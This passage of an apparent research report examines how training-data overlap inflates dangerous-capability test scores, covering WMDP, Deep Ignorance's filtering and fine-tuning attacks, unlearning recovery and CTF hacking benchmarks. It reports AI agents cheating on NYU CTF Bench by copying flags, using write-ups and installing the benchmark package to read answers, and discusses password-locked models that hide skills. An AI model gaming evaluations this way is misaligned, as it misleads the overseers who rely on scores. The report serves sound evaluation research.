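In the split-half experiments, the model trained on little except duplicates. Real fine-tuning data would contain far fewer, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a more realistic mixture. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of a given test item. The estimate comes from the search, where about 40% of the candidates sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates (40% of 0.1% is 0.04%).

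They applied that rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries. They trained copies of Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, on this mixture, and other copies on the clean set or on a mixture with exact duplicates. The table gives scores on the unseen half of MuSR after ten passes through the data.

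| Model | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the mysteries raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, compared with clean training, and the differences were statistically significant. Scores on the seen half rose by 13 to 17 points. After training on exact duplicates, both Qwen models answered at least 99% of the seen mysteries correctly, but they did about as well on the unseen half as the models trained on semantic duplicates.

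More than half of the 11-point gap for Olmo 3 arises because the clean model got worse. Its score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The contaminated model's best score, 62.4%, is only 5 points above the clean model's best. The two clean Qwen models kept improving between the fifth and tenth pass, which makes their results more trustworthy.

The amount of repetition also mattered. After five passes, semantic duplicates had no measurable effect on Olmo 3's score on the unseen half, but they had added 5 points for Qwen3 and 13 for Qwen3.5. In an earlier version of the paper, Spiesberger and colleagues reported a smaller effect on unseen items for Olmo 3 and none for Qwen3, and described the evidence as mixed. The newer runs provide clearer evidence, but the effect evidently depends on the model and the training settings.

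The "natural" rate of duplicates may not apply to other tests, because it comes from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems with many variants online. The rate for CodeForces was far lower, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. An assessor who collects material on one narrow subject might well match or exceed the MBPP rate, particularly by generating exercises with another model. With a general training set and a specialized test, the rate could be close to zero.

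### Why half a benchmark is not a clean held-out set

One way to handle overlap is to split a benchmark at random, train a model on one part and report its score on the other. This removes the inflation from learning answers to particular questions, but not the inflation from learning patterns that both parts share.

Training on exact duplicates of half the MuSR questions raised the model's score on the unseen half by 21 points, to 87.3%. It scored 87.9% on the seen half. An assessor who compared only those two scores would wrongly conclude that contamination had added about half a point, and would report 87% as the clean result.

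The same problem arises when the questions concern something dangerous. Suppose an assessor has 200 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, trains a model on 100 of them, and sees the model's score on the other 100 rise from 45% to 65%. The 65% is a fair estimate for new questions from the same source. It may be a poor estimate for faults that another laboratory would write up, and a poorer one for faults that arise in an attacker's own work. If the release decision depends on a 50% threshold, the assessor needs to know whether the model would also exceed 50% on those other faults, which this split cannot show.

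The gain on the unseen half can still be real, since fine-tuning can also bring out a skill the model already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted part of the subject. If an assessor trained such a model on half a benchmark, its score on the other half would rise, and the higher score would reflect what the model could actually do. The researchers caution that skills hidden this way may behave differently from skills that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons.

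Something similar may have happened in the natural-rate runs. Guessing would score 50% on mysteries with two suspects, and all three models started at or slightly above that level. Fine-tuning on data without duplicates raised both Qwen models' scores by about 8 points on the unseen half, and that part of the gain cannot come from contamination. The further 10 or 11 points could come from contamination or from learning to solve mysteries, because duplicates of MuSR mysteries are also good demonstrations of how to solve one.

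A control benchmark can help separate the two explanations. MBPP and HumanEval are the best-matched pair in this research, and the control did improve in that pair.

### Biology, chemistry and hacking tests

These experiments all used tests of reasoning, programming, mathematics or general knowledge. A brief search found no experiment that compared seen and unseen parts of a biology, chemistry or hacking test and included a control from other sources.

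The closest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to access. One of their tests used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth.

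This method works only if the training questions do not help the model answer the test questions in any other way. Deeb and Roger judged the original WMDP, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, unsuitable because some of its questions tested skills and others relied on the same information as each other. They filtered it to reduce leakage between questions, then trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The objection to random splits therefore applies to the original WMDP for a simpler reason than shallow generalization, because a random split can put a fact into the training questions that the model then needs for the test questions.

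On the filtered version, the retrained models returned to nearly their original accuracy on questions they had not practised. Deeb and Roger conclude that most of the knowledge had remained in the weights, since the practice questions could hardly have taught it. In this case, the higher accuracy on unseen WMDP questions correctly indicated what the models knew. But Deeb and Roger had deliberately suppressed that knowledge first, which makes recovery a more likely explanation than it would be for an ordinary model. They also did not test whether the gain extended to questions from another source.

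*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) compares its public biology questions with 122 that its creators withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is limited evidence that the public score is a reasonable guide to the more hazardous questions. But the same people wrote both sets, so the private questions are more like an unseen half of the same test than a control benchmark. The experiment also removed knowledge, and gains from added training may not spread in the same way.

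How far the MuSR and MBPP results apply to other tests probably depends on the form of the test. When a test covers unrelated facts and no two questions share a fact, training on one question does little to help with the others. A test in which every question involves finding the fault in a protocol is more uniform, so training on some questions may help more with the rest. Gains may also carry over between hacking challenges, since these involve programming, where Spiesberger and colleagues saw gains reach another benchmark. These are guesses based on the structure of the tests, and they do not justify subtracting 10 or 20 points from a biology score because of results on MuSR's murder mysteries.

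## Training on the papers from which the questions were written

Source overlap means training on the documents used to write a test's questions. The clearest public example involves WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge discussed above. Its creators assembled a collection of biology papers to go with it.

### WMDP and its collection of papers

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants wrote its four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They set out the steps of a possible attack and considered what an attacker would need to know, then left out the most sensitive knowledge and asked about subjects close to it. One biology question asks which viral vector (a modified virus that carries genes into cells, as in gene therapy) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

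According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan. The paper reports 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, but the biology set that later researchers use has 1,273.

The creators also wanted to test unlearning, which requires a "forget" corpus of text that represents the knowledge to remove. For biology, they used papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The main text of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes these as the papers used to generate the questions, while the appendix says only that the corpus "includes" such papers. The appendix is almost certainly more accurate. The corpus has 24,453 papers, so even if each of the 1,520 questions came from a different paper, the sources would make up only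 about 6% of it. The rest is presumably other research on the same subjects.

Fine-tuning a model on this corpus and then scoring it on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, is therefore source overlap. A single sentence in a paper could supply the answer to a question like the one about viral vectors. Outsiders can't remove only the source papers, because the test's creators have not published which question came from which paper.

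The cybersecurity corpus is less closely connected to its test. Its passages share a subject with the questions, but nothing suggests that the question writers worked from them. The corpus's creators searched GitHub for terms such as "network sniffing" and "firmware extraction", had a language model rate each passage for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10.

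The same problem can arise before any fine-tuning. WMDP-Bio's creators warn that it may over-represent memorized facts, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' original training data. They suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training data cutoff.

### Using the same papers for the filter and the attack

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving hazardous subjects out of an open-weight model's original training data can make the model hard to misuse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

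The researchers used the WMDP biology corpus in both stages of filtering. They first had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the original training data. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a second model, trained partly on the same papers, for review.

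For the attack, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on the papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions were written, then scored the models on WMDP-Bio. The training made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens (word fragments) over about 10,000 steps, and took around 17 hours on two high-end processors.

Before running these experiments, they found that a model could do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models given the answer options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%.

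O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" questions. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The second version has 1,076 questions in cloze format, in which the options never appear together. Researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusting for length. This version excludes 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C".

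| Model, before the attack | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Filtering lowered the score on every version. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions. They still scored 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust questions, perhaps because they retained some knowledge or because the robust set still contains some shortcuts.

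The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter had removed multiple-choice biology questions and left the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing documents that contained the listed terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains little of the difference.

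O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models also substantially resisted the attack through all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood.

### Which way the overlap pushes the score

A model trained on the papers used to write a test should score higher on that test than on an equally hard one written from other papers. A low score after such training is therefore stronger evidence of resistance than the same score after training on unrelated papers. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was unusually well matched to the test, and the filtered models still resisted it.

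A high score would have been much harder to interpret. Suppose the papers contain the answers to 80% of the questions. Assume also that the model does at least as well on those questions as on the rest, and never worse than the 25% it would get by guessing. If it scores 34% overall, its accuracy on the uncovered questions must be between 25% and 34%. If it scores 60%, its accuracy on them could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, because 69% on the covered questions and 25% on the others would give the same total:

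0.8 × 68.75 + 0.2 × 25 = 60%.

If a model was trained on the papers from which the questions were written, its overall score can't show whether it became generally knowledgeable about hazardous biology or learned mainly what those papers contain.

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports an experiment in which a small open model was fine-tuned after a procedure meant to remove its cybersecurity knowledge, and its score on WMDP-Cyber recovered. The interpretation of this result depends on the fine-tuning material, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text says it was the "retain" corpus, which covers general computing subjects such as databases and operating systems, while the caption to the results names the "forget" corpus, which contains hacking documents. If the main text is right, the model had probably kept the hacking knowledge, because documents about databases would be unlikely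 to teach it. If the caption is right, the model may have relearned the answers from the hacking documents.

Training on false material can even raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the last phase of training. They expected this to make the filtered models more ignorant, but it often raised their WMDP-Bio scores. They suspect that even false biology text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. A gain after training on biology text therefore doesn't show that the model learned the facts a question was meant to test.

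The direction of the bias depends on what someone does with the papers.

| Use of the source papers | Effect of the overlap on the score | Result that the overlap cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to restore or increase its knowledge | Raises it | A low score |
| Making a model unlearn their contents | Lowers it | A high score |
| Building a filter for the original training data | Lowers it | A high score |

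Unlearning research often falls in the second row. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses the WMDP corpora as the material to forget and WMDP as the test. A low score afterward may mean the model has lost hazardous knowledge in general, or only the knowledge in those documents.

*Deep Ignorance* used the papers both to build its filter's word list and to fine-tune the models in its attack. The filter may therefore have removed the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio more thoroughly than hazardous biology as a whole, in which case the low scores before the attack overstate the models' ignorance. This effect is probably modest, because terms on the word list as broad as "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution" made the filter remove far more than the material behind the questions. Since the attack used the same papers, its failure is better evidence about the subjects they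 cover than about hazardous subjects they leave out.

### What a low score after the attack leaves open

The argument that overlap strengthens a low score assumes that the papers did not harm the model's performance, as the altered logic puzzles mentioned earlier did. This is plausible for research papers but not guaranteed. The attack also used the papers without adding questions and answers. Another attacker might rewrite them as exercises, which could teach the same facts more effectively. O'Brien and colleagues accept that different attacks could probably elicit more capability from their models.

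The models were also small, and their developers stopped training once the unfiltered version had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. A larger model might learn more from the same papers. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that source overlap need not produce a high score, but it doesn't show how much the overlap would raise a current frontier model's score.

An attacker with the right paper may not need to train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the corpus, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract,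 so the result is better evidence that a model can find an answer in a text than that it understands the biology. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the paper could read it without the model's help.

It is also unclear how many attackers would have training data that matches their project as closely as the corpus matches WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could become a bottleneck, and cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP. However, *The WMDP Benchmark* gives that figure for developing the questions, and an attacker who wants papers doesn't need to pay experts to write a test. Knowing which papers matter may be harder. The WMDP corpus already reflects that expert judgement, so using it may make the simulated attacker look better informed than a real one.

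If a model scores below the threshold even after training on the papers from which the test questions were written, a lack of relevant training material probably doesn't explain the low score. If it scores above the threshold, the assessor needs a control benchmark built from other papers. The assessor could also use WMDP only for training and test on something else. OpenAI trained on WMDP in its assessment of gpt-oss.

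### How much of the test the papers cover

The size of the bias depends on how many of the questions the training papers answer. The unlearning method in *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lowers the probability of the most informative words in a text, such as names and dates, so it can only remove what the text contains. The paper lists as a limitation on applying the method to WMDP that the WMDP forget corpora don't cover every concept in the questions.

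They also compared the corpora with the questions. Keywords from the correct answer reportedly appear in the corpus, often by coincidence, for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. If these figures are right, the difference fits the way the creators built the corpora. The biology papers include actual sources of the questions, while the hacking documents came from a keyword search.

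A keyword match is weak evidence that the corpus contains an answer. In the earlier bread test, the answer to the question about dough that failed to rise was the temperature, a word that appears in almost every baking book, including many that never mention cold dough. In a corpus of more than 24,000 papers, most common terms in virology will appear somewhere, often in a sentence unrelated to the question. The count can also miss real overlap, because a paper may give the answer in other words.

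Comparing the count with a baseline would make it more informative. The WMDP creators also collected 66,360 general biology papers, excluding those in the forget corpus, and a random sample of these equal in size to the forget corpus could serve as the baseline. If the sample contained the answer keywords for 80% of the questions, most of the 92.9% would reflect the ordinary vocabulary of biology. If it contained them for 30%, the forget corpus would be much more closely tied to the test than biology papers in general.

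Even with a baseline, a count of keywords can't show whether the model could answer the question from the passage. Someone has to find the passage and check whether it is enough to answer the question. The questions that O'Brien and colleagues generated from abstracts suggest one way to do this at scale, which is to give a model each question with and without the passage and see whether it answers correctly only with the passage.

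The coverage figures still give some idea of how large the bias might be. Suppose training on the papers adds 20 points to a model's accuracy on the questions they answer, and nothing on the rest. The overall score would then rise by about 19 points if the papers answer 92.9% of the questions, or about 9 if they answer 46.1%. The real coverage is probably lower than either figure because many matches are coincidental, unless the count also missed many answers that are worded differently in the papers.

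### Testing on facts that the training material cannot reveal

Deeb and Roger choose test facts about which the training material reveals almost nothing, instead of estimating how much it reveals. They divide a set of facts into a training part and a test part so that someone who knew every training fact still couldn't work out a test fact. For example, knowing that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.

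Because of this independence, they could treat recovered accuracy in the retraining test described earlier as a sign that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

They built four datasets:

- **Years** asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- **MMLU** uses the general knowledge test of that name, with its subjects sorted into ten groups that share little information. The model trains on four groups and takes the test on a fifth.
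- **WMDP-Deduped** is the filtered version of WMDP mentioned earlier, without the chemistry questions.
- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years, which no model could know beforehand. The model first learns these by fine-tuning and then unlearns them.

WMDP needed the most work, because many of its questions overlap. For instance, two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee are worded almost identically. Deeb and Roger compared embeddings of the questions and of the answers, and removed items that were too similar. They set a stricter cut-off for biology than for cybersecurity, and checked by hand that pairs just below the cut-offs did not seem to concern the same fact. Only 785 of the 3,260 questions remained, though they say that most of the removed questions were false positives.

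To measure how much knowledge survived, they used a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Both accuracies are for the test part. The original model gets the same practice, so the comparison accounts for any gain from familiarity with the question format.

For knowledge from a model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, in runs where unlearning lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. This rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 52.8%. That is 27.8 points above guessing, compared with 35 for the original model, so about 79% of the knowledge the test can detect would have survived. A model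 that had lost all of it would still score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%.

For the invented birthdays, however, two of the three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, so knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from original training. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind and left the question open.

The researchers also used the birthdays to check that the two parts were independent. They took a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays, trained it on the training part, and got a best score of 31.2% on the test part. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they tried several learning rates and recorded the best result from each run. Picking the highest of many scores on a few hundred questions could account for much of the difference.

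Such a design can be sensitive to small mistakes in the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once in the birthday data with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the information that the model had unlearned. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

Hu and colleagues use a similar control for a different kind of attack. They retrained unlearned models on 40 of 400 questions about fictitious authors, and trained a model that had never seen any of the 400 on the same 40. The average probability that this model gave to the correct answers rose by 0.05, which is the gain from the 40 questions alone. The rise was 0.15 for a model unlearned with their own method, and 0.47 and 0.67 for models unlearned with two older methods. Most of the gain in the last two must have come from knowledge that unlearning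 had not removed.

No one can run this control exactly for WMDP on an ordinary model, because its training data probably covered many of the facts. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a reasonable substitute. If training them on four fifths of the WMDP-Deduped biology questions raised their scores on the remaining fifth, the split would still leak facts or shortcuts.

If the training material covers only facts independent of those tested, an assessor can rule it out as the source of the test answers. Any gain must then come from knowledge the model already had or from getting better at the test's format or shortcuts, and training a suitable comparison model in the same way helps to separate these. This design is useful when fine-tuning is meant to bring out hidden knowledge. But an attacker may also fine-tune a model to teach it something new, and the design deliberately excludes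 the material that would teach the test facts. An assessor who relied on it alone could miss the danger of a model learning the hazardous literature.

The design also works only for facts. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP, such as those about which input makes a piece of code return a certain value. These questions share templates and rely on similar knowledge. They say that a skill like programming is hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. Most hacking tests measure such skills, and practice on one challenge is supposed to help with the next.

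## Training on past hacking competitions and testing on others

Practice on some capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) should help a model solve others, so an assessor who fine-tunes one for hacking can only choose how closely the training and test challenges are related. Assessors commonly train on some competitions and test on others.

### Public challenges and published solutions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that CTFtime, a website that tracks CTF competitions, recorded 192 online events between January and August 2025. Contestants often publish write-ups afterwards that explain step by step how they solved a challenge and may include the flag. Teachers and volunteers also archive old challenges for others to practise on.

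Three widely used public benchmarks draw on only six competition series.

| Benchmark | Challenges | Source | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, an educational platform | High school |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, 2017–2023 | University |
| Cybench | 40 | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert, 2022–2024 | Professional |

A developer who trains on public CTF material is therefore likely to include solutions to these challenges unless someone removes them. Many other developers train on this material. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that CTF platforms now serve as both tests and training grounds. In one project it lists, researchers fine-tuned a model on 300 write-ups from HackTheBox, one of the sources of Cybench.

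Organisers also seem to return to old ideas. The competition CorCTF had a challenge named "vmquack" in 2021 and one named "vmquacksrevenge" in 2022. Another, 0CTF, used the name "babyheap" in 2017 and 2019, and "babyheap2018" in 2018. Challenges with similar names may still be different, but a sequel probably has something in common with the original.

### Cyber-Zero: training on write-ups

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned write-ups into training examples without running the challenges. They collected write-ups from CTFtime and discarded any that were shorter than 1,000 characters or had no verifiable flag. They also removed write-ups from competitions covered by the three benchmarks above, which they used as tests. This left 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges, from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025.

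They then had two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, act out each solution. One copy played a contestant who could see the challenge but not the write-up. The other played the computer's command line, using the write-up and the flag to invent plausible output and to give small hints when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept runs that ended with the correct flag and passed quality checks. They fine-tuned several open-weight models, including Qwen3, on 9,464 of these runs.

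The paper reports an average gain of 13.1 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The like-for-like gain is probably 11.4 points, the figure in the paper's conclusion. The discrepancy seems to come from InterCode-CTF, where the researchers excluded nine unusable challenges out of 100. Before fine-tuning, the model apparently solved 60 challenges, which is 60.0% of the original 100 but 65.9% of the remaining 91. The 13.1-point figure uses 60.0% as the starting score, but the score after training, 82.4%, corresponds to 75 out of 91.

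### CTF-Dojo: training on working challenges

For a second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used challenges that a model could run. They took 658 from an archive maintained by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. The challenges came from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on 486 successful runs, with at most two per challenge.

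They removed only three challenges by hand because the test benchmarks included them. This exclusion rule is much looser than Cyber-Zero's, since it leaves other challenges from the same competitions in the training data.

The table shows the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the challenges the researchers could set up, with point gains in brackets.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
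|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% (+16.5) | 13.5% (+8.8) | 17.5% (+12.5) | 33.4% (+11.4) |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% (+17.6) | 10.4% (+5.7) | 17.5% (+12.5) | 31.9% (+9.9) |

The smaller 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions each gained 5.6 points on average from CTF-Dojo. The Cybench figures are the least reliable, because a gain of 12.5 points means only five more solved challenges. Before any fine-tuning, the larger model solved two Cybench challenges and the 14-billion-parameter model solved five, so the larger model's low starting score may have been partly bad luck.

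The CTF-Dojo project also found write-ups for 150 of its 658 challenges and gave them to models as hints, after deleting the flags. Six models solved an average of 168 challenges without the write-ups and 217 with them. If the 49 extra solutions all came from the 150 challenges that had a write-up, the hints raised the success rate on those challenges by about 33 percentage points. A model that remembered a test challenge's write-up from training might get similar help.

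The researchers removed the write-ups from the runs before using them for training. Two of them also checked a fifth of the runs by hand for copied or paraphrased hints. This keeps the text of the write-ups out of the training data, but the ideas remain because the successful runs show the model carrying them out.

### What removing whole competitions leaves in

Removing a whole competition from the training data takes out the test challenges along with other work by the same organisers, including most sequels. But it can't catch a challenge reused in a different competition, because the copy has a different label.

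The Cyber-Zero rule is also ambiguous about what counts as a competition. It could cover every CSAW event or only the 2017–2023 events used in NYU CTF Bench. On the second reading, write-ups from CSAW 2024 could stay in, along with any ideas its organisers reused from earlier years.

Neither exclusion rule mentions challenge authors, who may write for several competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) notes that some organisations that host CTFs also compete in them. Someone who wrote a test challenge may therefore also have written some of the training material, as an organiser of another event or as a contestant publishing write-ups.

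Techniques are bound to recur across competitions. In the CTF-Dojo project, Zhuo and colleagues found that write-ups were especially helpful in categories such as cryptography, which they say often depend on reusable methods. An attacker would want a model to learn these methods, so an assessor has no reason to remove them all. Overlap becomes a problem when a training challenge is so similar to a test challenge that the same solution works for both with minor changes. Spiesberger and colleagues found many such pairs in competition programming. Neither of the rules used here would detect such a pair if the challenges came from different competitions.

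Some of the improvement in these experiments clearly isn't contamination, because the trained models got stuck less often, which makes a model more useful to an attacker against any target. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got stuck repeating the same command in 46.4% of its completed runs before the Cyber-Zero training and 19.2% afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 17.4% to 7.4%.

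The two training sets also produced similar gains, although Cyber-Zero's had almost twenty times as many runs. If hidden copies of test challenges explained most of the improvement, the larger set would probably have had a bigger advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because CTF-Dojo's looser rule may have let in challenges more similar to the test challenges.

In another Cyber-Zero experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF after training on a tenth of the training challenges and 73.6% after training on all of them. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied practice. But adding challenges also makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles a test challenge, and it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each effect contributed.

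### Splitting by challenge, competition, date or technique

An assessor can separate training and test challenges in several ways, each of which corresponds to a different assumption about the attacker.

| Split by | Removed from training | What may remain | Attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The test challenges and their write-ups | Sequels and other work by the same organisers | One whose target is very similar to a documented one |
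| Competition | Everything from the tested competitions | Copies in other competitions, shared authors, common techniques | One who knows the field but not this organiser's past work |
| Date | Everything published after a cut-off, with only later challenges in the test | Older challenges whose ideas reappear in the test | One who has studied everything published so far and faces a new target |
| Technique | Every challenge that depends on a tested technique | General computing and hacking skills | One who faces a kind of flaw that nobody has documented |

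Training on older competitions and testing on newer ones comes closest to simulating an attacker who faces a new target. A real attacker can study every past competition, including last year's edition of the one in the test, so removing that material would make the simulated attacker too weak. But an attacker can't study a solution that nobody has published yet. The model may benefit if an organiser reuses an old idea in a new challenge, just as a real attacker may benefit if a target repeats a known mistake. The score would still be too high if organisers reuse ideas more often than software developers repeat mistakes.

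Splitting training and test challenges by technique is too strict for most purposes, because few attackers need to invent a new kind of attack. Even a split by date can be too strict when the attacker plans to exploit a published vulnerability in an unpatched system. Some Cybench challenges involve such publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. When testing for this threat, it is fair to train the model on published explanations of the vulnerability, but not on the flag of a particular challenge.

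Neither Cyber-Zero nor CTF-Dojo split its training and test data by date. Both training sets include material from as late as 2025, while the challenges in NYU CTF Bench end in 2023 and those in Cybench end in 2024. Some of the training material may therefore build on ideas that first appeared in the test challenges.

An assessor can remove write-ups from the fine-tuning data, but the base model's original training may already have included them. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning cancels part of the effect of this earlier exposure, since both versions had the same original training. But the effect remains in the final score, which a developer compares with a threshold.

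### Testing on challenges newer than the model

Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for Cybench to reduce the risk that models had already seen the challenges. Nearly half of the 40 challenges appeared after December 2023, the training cut-off of seven of the eight models they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a later cut-off. More than half of the challenges were old enough to have been in the training data of all eight models. Choosing recent challenges also gives less protection with newer models, because their training data may extend past 2024 and cover the whole benchmark.

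Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by entering models in live competitions. Their system, CTFusion, runs several AI agents through one team account. It hides each agent's progress from the others and sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the experiment barely disturbs the competition. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five competitions in 2025, using two existing agent programs.

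The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those from NYU CTF Bench. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have contributed to the gap. But the live challenges may also have been harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of contamination. NYU CTF Bench comes from a university-level competition, while one of the five live competitions was SekaiCTF, which Zhang and colleagues class as professional.

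Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, which could make comparisons between old and new challenges fairer. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and without extra guidance the models solved only challenges that the first team had solved in 11 minutes or less. If agents still did worse on new challenges than on old ones with similar solving times, difficulty would be a less likely explanation.

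Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of contamination with another experiment on NYU CTF Bench. They instructed agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). The researchers conclude that a significant share of the original success probably came from recalling known solutions.

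This evidence is fairly weak. A model may not be able to identify which ideas come from remembered write-ups, and the instruction may also have reduced its use of ordinary security knowledge. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors assuming the results are independent, though comparing results on each challenge could be more precise.

The evidence that agents look up answers is much stronger. When Lee and colleagues gave one of the agent programs a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which gives access to every flag, and read the answer from it.

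If those two percentages cover all three models on the 180 challenges tested, the search tool added 62 solutions. That is fewer than the 71 logged cases, so looking up answers could account for the whole gain. Hamin and Edelman found a far smaller effect on Cybench, where 0.3% of logs showed successful cheating. An assessor who allows browsing therefore has to either block pages that contain solutions, as OpenAI tried to do with a blocklist for gpt-oss, or use challenges with no published solutions.

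Live challenges meet that second condition only while the competition lasts. Once contestants publish their write-ups, a later model may train on them or find them online. Comparing that model with an earlier one then requires a new competition, which may be easier or harder than the last.

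## What is lost when related material is left out

A rule that removes leaked answers usually removes some legitimate study material too. In the earlier bread example, a model trained on the bakers' handbook scored 85% on the test but would solve only 57% of a real bakery's problems. If an assessor excludes the handbook because the test questions came from it, the score is 45%. That is 12 points below the 57% an attacker with the handbook could reach, while the score with the handbook included is 28 points above it.

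Leaving related material out of the fine-tuning data can lower a model's test score even when an attacker could get much better performance from the same model. The data may lack examples of the type of task in the test, or background knowledge that any serious attacker would include. It may also omit a whole subfield because one test question touches on it.

### Four exclusion rules, from narrow to broad

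Each rule in this table removes its own material and everything covered by the rows above it.

| What the rule removes | In the bread example | What an attacker would have kept | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
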